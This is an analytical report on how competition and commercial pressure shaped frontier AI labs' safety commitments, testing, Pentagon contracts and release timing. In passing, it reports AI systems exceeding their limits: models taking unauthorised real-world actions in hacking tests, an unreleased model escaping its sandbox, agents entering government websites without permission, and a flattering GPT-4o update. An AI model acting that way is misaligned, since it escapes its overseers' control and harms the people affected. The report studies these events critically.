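The change in February 2026 was much larger. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company made three new commitments about "highly capable" models, meaning those that could fully automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as weapons or AI itself:

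- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good.
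- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic's commitments do not require any delay when several labs are close together and at least one is careless, which may be the most likely situation. Even when Anthropic has a clear lead, they give limited protection, because they could require it to give up that lead but never to fall behind. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead of its rivals but needs nine months to make a model safe. It would have to wait at first, but if a rival caught up after six months, it could go ahead with three months of safety work unfinished.

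In April Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, which keeps the option open without creating a duty.

Anthropic also took on new duties. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals, called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. The goals aren't binding, but Anthropic grades itself on them in public. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company finished one goal, an automated system for finding ways around its weapons filters, almost three months early. Anthropic explains in its policy that it set up the roadmap because safety work "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". The reports and goals give the public and staff more information than they had before, but they don't limit what Anthropic may build.

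### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

Anthropic's main argument is that a pause by one lab could make the world less safe. If a careful lab stopped while careless ones went on, it would lose its ability to do useful research and leave the careless ones to set the pace. Anthropic also said that its tests had been too ambiguous to persuade others to act, that governments had been slow to regulate, and that no company could meet some of the higher requirements alone. A report from the research institute RAND had called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

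The company was blunter in a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost quotes. It cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. He asks, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" Critics add that the old promise read as unconditional, and that Anthropic could have worded it differently if it was meant to depend on other labs. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, also describe the old policy as a commitment to pause. Defenders of the rewrite reply that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors didn't make similar ones.

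The defenders are right that revising a policy openly is better than breaking it secretly, but people value a promise like this because they expect the company to keep it when doing so becomes expensive. Anthropic had met the ASL-3 requirements at what it called reasonable cost. It conceded in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which one lab pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". It therefore withdrew the promise before it had to stop anything to keep it.

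The commitment is clearly weaker than it was, and Anthropic itself says competition is part of the reason. But there is no public evidence that investors demanded the change, and Anthropic may have feared careless rivals as much as lost profits.

The rewrite is also evidence against the "race to the top" theory that rivals would copy Anthropic's high standards. Anthropic lowered one of its standards because it couldn't rely on rivals to copy it.

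### Restraint since the money arrived

Anthropic has still accepted some burdens. It applied ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because its researchers could no longer show that its models were safe without them, though it wasn't certain that the models needed them. No law required the safeguards, and the company credits the old policy with pushing it to build better filters.

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, took unauthorised actions in the real world during tests of their hacking abilities. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic took steps to pause training while it investigated, but the company was also reportedly working on more powerful models. That September, Dario Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. Anthropic had far more to lose in 2026 than when it held back Claude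 in 2022, so a pause is stronger evidence of restraint, as long as it stopped a substantial amount of training for a substantial time. Earlier in 2026, the company also refused the Pentagon's terms for using its models.

These decisions show that Anthropic doesn't always put commercial interests first. None of them was as costly as a long delay to its best model while a competitor overtook it, which the old promise might eventually have required.

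### Two resignations and an unusual reply

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned on 9 February 2026, fifteen days before the new policy took effect. In a public letter he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, and that people at the company constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He also wrote about other world crises and said he hoped to study poetry. He didn't name any decision that Anthropic had got wrong or say where the pressure came from. His letter is some evidence of strain among senior safety staff, but it doesn't show that he left because of the policy.

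In September, Jacob Coxon made a more specific complaint, writing that Anthropic's staff understood the dangers but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. He thought the safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, though Stanciuc notes that he didn't call it fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to build this kind of AI.

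Coxon, a pretraining researcher, was leaving the industry and reportedly gave up unvested equity, so a better job offer is unlikely to explain his departure. He reportedly said that Anthropic had not yet cut corners. He objected to the race and what he expected it to lead to, not to a particular launch.

Two serving team leaders at Anthropic largely agreed with this criticism. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He added that more senior employees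 worried more.

Marks's comment is among the best evidence that commercial pressure affects Anthropic, because he works there and made it while the company was preparing to sell shares. Still, it is one person's view of the industry, and he gives no example of money changing a decision. The replies also suggest that Anthropic's staff can speak more freely than OpenAI's could before May 2024. Anthropic's policy prohibits agreements that stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. But both men stayed, and a company can discuss a danger openly and still add to it.

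### What METR found

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, examined Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with the company that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment as of July. But their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

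If the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, it will rise as the models improve unless Anthropic's safeguards improve just as fast. METR wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but did neither.

METR then studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when they included other developers' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams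 Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI and saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling in the pace of progress as a threshold. It defines a doubling as two years of normal progress in one year, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the difference. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in training, a doubled year would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase (nine times nine). A lab moving at that speed has much less time to notice and fix a problem before a stronger model arrives.

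In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its progress "by less than a factor of 2". METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in the private version that its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

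Anthropic's public wording was accurate but misleading, since few readers would guess that "less than 2" meant 1.97. It isn't obvious that money was the motive, because faster progress might worry regulators but might also attract investors.

Anthropic became more candid as its share sale approached. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of its filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November, it added that this had happened in the past. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced in the filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Companies that mislead investors can face lawsuits,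 so going public may have made Anthropic disclose more than its voluntary policy had.

### What outsiders cannot check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a good reason for anyone who fears a race, but the redactions also protect trade secrets, and outsiders can't tell which purpose mattered more. The missing material includes forecasts for future models. Anthropic has not said which models led it to decide that it had met the threshold, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

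That decision could soon matter for Anthropic's promise to delay, because the promise covers only highly capable models, which Anthropic defines by the same threshold. Once it has such a model, or is about to, it will have to judge whether it is clearly ahead of everyone else. If it is, it must delay until it can show the risk is contained. If it thinks a rival is close behind, it can usually carry on. It will make that judgement using evidence that few outsiders can see, while it owes hundreds of billions of dollars for computers. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can require an outside review of any risk report, but Anthropic's policy allows that review to be private.

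## What did the labs do when the Pentagon demanded fewer restrictions?

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to give up two limits, and the government tried to cut it off from the whole defence industry. On the day Anthropic's deadline expired, OpenAI agreed to a contract with limits that mostly follow existing law. Google signed about two months later, with weaker limits than OpenAI's.

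Three labs rarely face such similar demands from the same customer at nearly the same time, so their responses are useful evidence of what each lab would insist on. They are weaker evidence of how commercial pressure works, because the government made threats that no ordinary customer could make.

### What Anthropic refused to give up

An AI company's usage policy can forbid uses that the law allows. Under an "all lawful uses" contract, the company gives up those extra restrictions, so the customer may use the model for anything legal.

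American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's policy for military users already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, but not those two prohibitions.

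A fully autonomous weapon chooses and attacks targets without a person's approval. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and he did not reject them in principle. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) Amodei objected that current models were not reliable enough to run them.

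He argued that surveillance law was out of date. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. An analyst might need days to work out from these records where one person works, worships and sees a doctor, but an AI system could do it for millions of people. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would not prevent such analysis.

The Pentagon's supporters reply that elected leaders should make these decisions. In a statement from the America First Policy Institute, the lawyer Joel Thayer accepted that a company may decline the government's business, but said it can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". This is a reasonable concern about a supplier that is hard to replace, but it is weaker here because the Pentagon had accepted the two limits for about two years and Amodei had offered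 to help it move to another supplier.

### From ultimatum to appeal

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger and the second as essential.

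Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Amodei, told him by email that "we are very close here".

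Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that officials had unlawfully punished the company for criticising them in public. She also found that Anthropic could not reach, change or switch off a model after delivering it. But she noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

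The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., however, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the other law, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing permitted work.

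Katsas's concern would apply even if Anthropic could not change a model after delivery, since a developer could train reluctance into a model beforehand and testers might miss it. At the hearing in May, another judge called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But that is also true of every lab's models. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than its rivals, so its argument against Anthropic depended on distrust of the company.

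On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree. The Pentagon went ahead with replacing Claude in its classified work while the case was still in court. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that it was about to finish.

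### The three contracts compared

The Anthropic column below describes the terms Anthropic refused to change, according to the California court's findings. The OpenAI column comes from clauses and explanations in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), including an amendment of 2 March. The Google column relies on press reports from late April.

| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
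|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Many military uses, subject to a usage policy | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | "Should not be used" for them, including target selection, without appropriate human oversight |
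| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | "Should not be used" for domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight |
| Technical safeguards | Some built into the model; Anthropic can't see how the military uses it | OpenAI runs its own filters in the cloud, and its cleared staff take part | Google must help adjust its filters at the government's request |
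| Company's power over use | Contractual limits only | Can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks it | No veto over lawful operational decisions |

OpenAI said that its contract had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. The claim has some merit on enforcement, because Anthropic would probably never know if an officer used Claude for something its policy forbade, whereas OpenAI might detect similar misuse of its own models.

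OpenAI's limit on weapons is narrower than Anthropic's because it applies only where some rule already requires human control. If the Pentagon changed its policy so that a drone swarm could defend a base without human control, the clause might no longer cover the swarm. OpenAI says this can't happen because the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) questions whether a contract can keep later changes from applying. The clauses OpenAI published give a date for only one Pentagon policy.

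OpenAI also argues that its models could not power fully autonomous weapons because they run only in the cloud. This restriction makes it harder to put a model inside a drone, but a model in a data centre could still choose the drone's targets.

OpenAI's March amendment addressed much of Amodei's concern about surveillance by covering data that the government buys. It also excludes intelligence agencies such as the NSA unless they sign a new agreement. But it prohibits only intentional surveillance, and Anthropic had warned the Pentagon that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended, for example during a search for foreign agents.

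OpenAI said it wanted to calm the dispute. It asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms and opposed the label on Anthropic. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He later apologised for the memo's tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) and said the memo did not reflect his considered views.

Google's wording is broader than OpenAI's in that it mentions target selection. But Google's "should not" is much weaker than OpenAI's "will not", and Google gave up any right to block a lawful operation. Its managers told staff that providing its commercial models on industry-standard terms was a responsible way to support national security.

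### Google's change of policy

In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract, Google decided to drop it and then published its AI Principles, which included a pledge not to build AI for weapons or abusive surveillance. That year it also withdrew its bid for another Pentagon contract, worth $10 billion. Demis Hassabis and Jeff Dean, later Google's chief scientist, signed a separate public pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. DeepMind's founders had already obtained a no-weapons promise when they sold the company to Google.

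On 4 February 2025, Google removed the two prohibitions. In an interview that year, Hassabis said the world had become more dangerous and that companies needed to work with democratic governments. He also said the principles had not changed, because Google had always required a project's benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

That is hard to accept. The 2018 rules required Google to turn down a weapons project even if its managers thought the benefits were large, whereas the new ones let them approve it. An "any lawful purpose" contract also makes it hard to weigh the benefits against the risks, because Google agrees to supply the model before it knows what the military will do with it.

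Google still refused some military work. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. Bloomberg reported that the decision followed an internal ethics review, though Google officially cited a lack of resources.

### Turner's attempt to stop the deal

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent about two months trying to stop Google from signing. He thought the company could ignore a hundred ordinary engineers who threatened to quit, but not Dean. In late February he organised a petition asking Dean to block any deal without limits like Anthropic's, and about 250 colleagues signed it.

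He then wrote a 25-page proposal for terms that Google could offer the Pentagon. A person would have to control each use of force, and a neutral auditor would check this. The military could not use Google's AI to turn bulk data into profiles of people it wasn't already investigating. Dean would appoint a seven-person board to review defence contracts, and the board could delay a contract by at most ten days. Google's chief executive could overrule its advice, but would have to disclose this to AI staff in a yearly report.

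By Turner's account, Dean did not take up the idea when they met in March. Hassabis received the proposal on 1 April and told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They referred him to their own staff, who liked it but said an answer would take months. News of the deal broke on 27 April, after more than 600 employees had signed a letter asking Google to refuse classified work.

Turner resigned over the deal. He had no new job and says he turned down approaches from OpenAI. He knew of only one other person who had left because of the contract, a director working on Android security. Dean stayed until August.

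Other evidence supports the public parts of this story. The New York Times quoted from the petition and reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google, partly because several of its researchers had backed Anthropic in court. The docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse includes a supporting brief that Google and OpenAI employees filed in March. The account of what happened to the proposal inside Google depends on Turner, who chose to leave out most of what people told him privately.

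Turner is guessing that Dean could have stopped the deal. Dean might have persuaded Google to walk away, but he could hardly have won the terms Turner wanted, because the Pentagon required "any lawful use" in every AI contract. Turner also sees the contract as proof that Hassabis's influence inside Google achieved little. That assumes Hassabis wanted stricter terms, and his public statements suggest he may have been content with the ones Google accepted.

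### Principle, money or fear of the government?

Anthropic was defending terms it already had, while OpenAI was negotiating its first contract for classified work. The three companies also did not make their choices independently. OpenAI signed after Hegseth had threatened Anthropic, and Google signed after he had carried out the threat. Google also sells cloud services across the government and was fighting federal antitrust cases, so it had more to lose by angering the administration.

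An ordinary customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere, but it can't forbid thousands of other companies to deal with that supplier. Before the designation, an official had promised to make Anthropic "pay a price", according to Scientific American. If Google gave in because it feared the same treatment, its contract is an example of political pressure, even though the fear was partly about money.

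Anthropic's direct loss from the Pentagon was modest, since its main agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about four days of the company's revenue in early 2026. The threatened boycott was far more serious. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 if the courts let them stand. Investors and more than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns. Amodei knew about the threat when he refused, and the company has kept the two limits since. This is among the best evidence that a frontier lab will sometimes risk a lot of money for a principle, though there is no sign its investors asked it to give in.

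Refusing also brought Anthropic some benefits. Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reports that ChatGPT uninstalls rose nearly 300% after OpenAI's announcement, and that Claude briefly became the most popular app in the United States. Anthropic could not have counted on this, and most of its revenue comes from businesses. But a lab that sells itself as the responsible choice also loses something if it gives in publicly.

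A lab's military terms are not a reliable guide to the rest of its safety work. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's demand but later cancelled a model that failed its safety tests. On 24 February, the day Hegseth set his deadline, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training. That promise could have stopped its next model. In the same week, Anthropic risked billions of dollars to keep limits on two military uses.

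## How does competition lead to less testing and earlier release?

Each extra week a lab spends testing a finished model is a week in which a rival may launch first. If being first is worth a lot, the lab may test less than it would without competitors, and its rivals may then cut their own tests to keep up. This can happen even if all of them would rather be careful. Several releases since 2022 fit this account. But labs have also held models back, usually when they were ahead or had just had an accident.

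### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the problem mathematically. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, which works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. The paper calls e "enmity", meaning how much a team dislikes losing. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

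Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader's safety level follows in four steps:

1. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a level just below s − Δ.
2. If the follower does that, it wins, and its expected payoff is about s − Δ.
3. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e).
4. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

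In the paper's model, the leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is more than 1.

Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2, e is 1, and both teams start with complete safety. The follower cuts its safety to 0.79 and takes the lead, so the leader cuts to 0.98 and regains it. They continue until the follower has no precautions left and the leader's safety is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If e is only 0.4, they stop when the leader's safety is 0.5 and the follower's is 0.3. The follower would then get 0.3 from overtaking and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 from letting the leader win, so it gains nothing by cutting further.

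The number of teams also affects the risk. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1 and e is 1, the paper's formulas give an average disaster risk of 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Halving e reduces the two-team risk to 42%. With e still at 1, the two-team risk would fall from 67% to 50% if neither team knew anyone's capability, including its own. Teams cut their precautions the most when they know they are nearly equal in capability, and frontier labs can judge how close they are by using one another's products.

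Commercial pressure would raise e, since a lab with huge bills has more to lose by coming second. But e would also be high at a lab with no investors if its founders thought their rivals were reckless. The model therefore explains how a race reduces safety, but not whether money or fear of rivals drives the race.

### Does safety really cost speed?

The most important assumption is that each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by the same amount. If safety reduced speed half as much, a lead of 0.2 would protect the leader as well as a lead of 0.4 does in the original model, and the leader's safety level at an e of 1 would double to 0.4. If safety helped a team win, it would have no reason to cut it. Safety does sometimes help AI products compete, as training on human feedback did. The assumption fits an extra month of testing before a launch much better.

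Armstrong and colleagues also assume a single race with one winner, in which each team makes one choice and a disaster is equally bad for everyone. Later work changes some of these assumptions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), development takes many rounds. Precautions take extra resources and slow participants down, but only those who skip them bear the risk. This is closer to the position of a company that loses customers because its chatbot is faulty. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the original model to study a promise by firms to share extreme profits, which makes losing less bad, much as a lower e does.

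Other papers disagree about whether racing is rational. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that shared danger gives each side little reason to let the other go first, because both expect to suffer from a disaster whoever causes it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects to treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race and that people overestimate the benefits of winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) assumes that a country which races runs a 15% risk of catastrophe, and finds that self-interest could still lead countries to agree to stop, depending largely on how big an advantage the winner gets. These three papers deal largely with rivalry between countries, and a company that might go bankrupt after falling behind has less freedom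 to wait.

### How much faster do rivals go?

The economist Gan (2026) tries to quantify the effect in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. He models the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his model, each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable.

| Situation in Gan's model | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
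|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs, with speed no help in winning | 55 months | 12% |
| One common limit for all three labs | 69 months | 6% |

Labs go too fast for two reasons. A catastrophe at one lab would destroy the value of all three, but each lab counts only its own loss. Arriving early also improves a lab's chance of winning the market, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. As a result, a racing lab will accept another month's delay only if that month reduces the danger 33 times as much as it would need to under a common limit.

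Gan's figures for racing labs are assumptions. He took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the competition so that labs would race at that speed. His model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to produce such a race, but not that real labs are in one. He attributes either 91% or 39% of the extra risk to the contest for the market, depending on which of the two causes he removes first. He also leaves out the revenue labs earn during the race.

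When he made every lab spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the labs responded by putting more into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe fell only to about 54%. Rules that require more safety work may achieve less than expected if they leave labs free to speed up.

### Five releases

**GPT-4 in India.** In late 2022 Microsoft ran a small test of an early version of GPT-4 in its search engine, Bing, with some users in India. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve such tests, but it had not reviewed this one. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to the New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed both that it had and that the board had not reviewed it. Users complained of strange behaviour, and after the wider launch in February 2023 the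 chatbot insulted and threatened some people. There is no public evidence that Microsoft skipped the review because of a rival's deadline, and poor communication between the two companies could also explain it.

**Google's answer to ChatGPT.** The link with competition is much clearer here, because Google already had a similar chatbot and had been reluctant to release it. In January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT appeared, the New York Times reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept and had created a fast track for ethics reviews. In February, an advertisement showed Google's chatbot, Bard, getting a fact about a telescope wrong, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google opened Bard to the public in March. Bloomberg reported in April that staff had found Bard giving dangerous advice about scuba diving and landing a plane, and that the head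 of the review group had overruled colleagues who said it wasn't ready. She replied that the decision wasn't hers alone and that senior leaders had chosen a limited, experimental launch. Bloomberg didn't report that anyone had been hurt by the advice.

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported in July that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into about a week, and that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew the results. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the tests had taken nine days. OpenAI said that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

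The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, allege in a lawsuit that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o out to beat Google. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. Even if OpenAI did rush the release, an extra month of catastrophic-risk tests might not have helped, because those tests measured abilities such as hacking and weapon-making, not how the model treated a distressed teenager over several months.

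In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people, that OpenAI now gave staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, when they had once had months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the work. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. METR also noted that it had tested the o3 model in a relatively short time before its release that month.

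No known harm followed from o3's short tests. But later that month OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged some of their worst ideas, and withdrew it within days. In this case testers had enough time to notice the problem. OpenAI admitted that some expert testers had felt that something was off, and that it had launched the update anyway because the users who tried it liked it.

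Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the safety report it had promised governments it would publish for major models. It published a short model card about three weeks later and a fuller report after that. Google said that the first release was experimental and that it had tested the model. In August, 60 British legislators accused the company of breaking its promise. The public evidence shows that Google published late, not that it shortened its testing, and nobody has linked the delay to any harm. But the delay meant that outsiders couldn't check Google's tests until people were already using the model.

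The evidence that competition affected the release date is strongest for Bard and good for GPT-4o. In the other cases, the link is mostly an inference from the crowded market. Journalists are more likely to hear about a rushed launch than a calm one, so these five cases can't show how common rushing is.

OpenAI's point about automation has some merit, because tests that once took weeks can now take an afternoon. But automated tests check for problems that somebody has already thought of. If people need two months of experimenting to discover a new kind of danger, a lab that gives them one week will miss it, however many automated tests it runs.

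### Permission to follow a careless rival

Some labs' safety frameworks account for competition. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the other developer's.

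Anthropic's policy once had a similar clause with an earlier trigger. It could apply when another developer had passed or was about to pass a danger threshold without adequate safeguards, even if that developer had released nothing. Anthropic would then have had to publicly acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Since February 2026, the policy has relied on conditional promises to delay, which mostly lapse when a rival is close behind, so Anthropic has less need for such an exception.

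The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was the vaguest. Google wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Google didn't specify what event would release it from the protocols, or promise to announce a change.

These clauses are easier to justify for some risks than for others. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to make a certain poison, a second lab protects nobody by refusing to answer the same question. But each system that might escape human control adds a separate chance of an accident, so a rival's carelessness does not make a lab's own model any less dangerous.

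The clauses could also lower standards step by step. Suppose three labs have safeguards that stop 95% of dangerous requests, and a fourth releases a model whose safeguards stop only 40%. One of the three drops to 80%, still far above the fourth lab. Another then points to that lab and drops to 81%. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether the condition is met. Outsiders can more easily check its promise to announce any change.

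### When labs took their time

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. It says it spent more than six months of that time making the model safer. Although OpenAI held back the public release, its main partner ran the unreviewed test in India during those months.

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, only to selected organisations. It wanted defenders to repair the flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic gave up sales to the general public, though it could still charge the organisations that had access.

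In both cases the lab was well ahead of its rivals in capability, and in the race model a larger lead allows more safety. OpenAI had a much smaller lead over Google when it launched GPT-4o. Three launches are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that a lab's willingness to wait depends partly on its position relative to rivals and not only on its principles.

Labs don't routinely publish how long testers had with each finished model, so the most useful evidence from 2026 is about whether labs paused training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again in September, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, including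 by entering government websites without permission.

A few days later, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised security concerns (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar". Persistence makes an agent more valuable to customers, so OpenAI was delaying the model over a feature that would have helped sell it.

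### Why the chief executives want to slow down together

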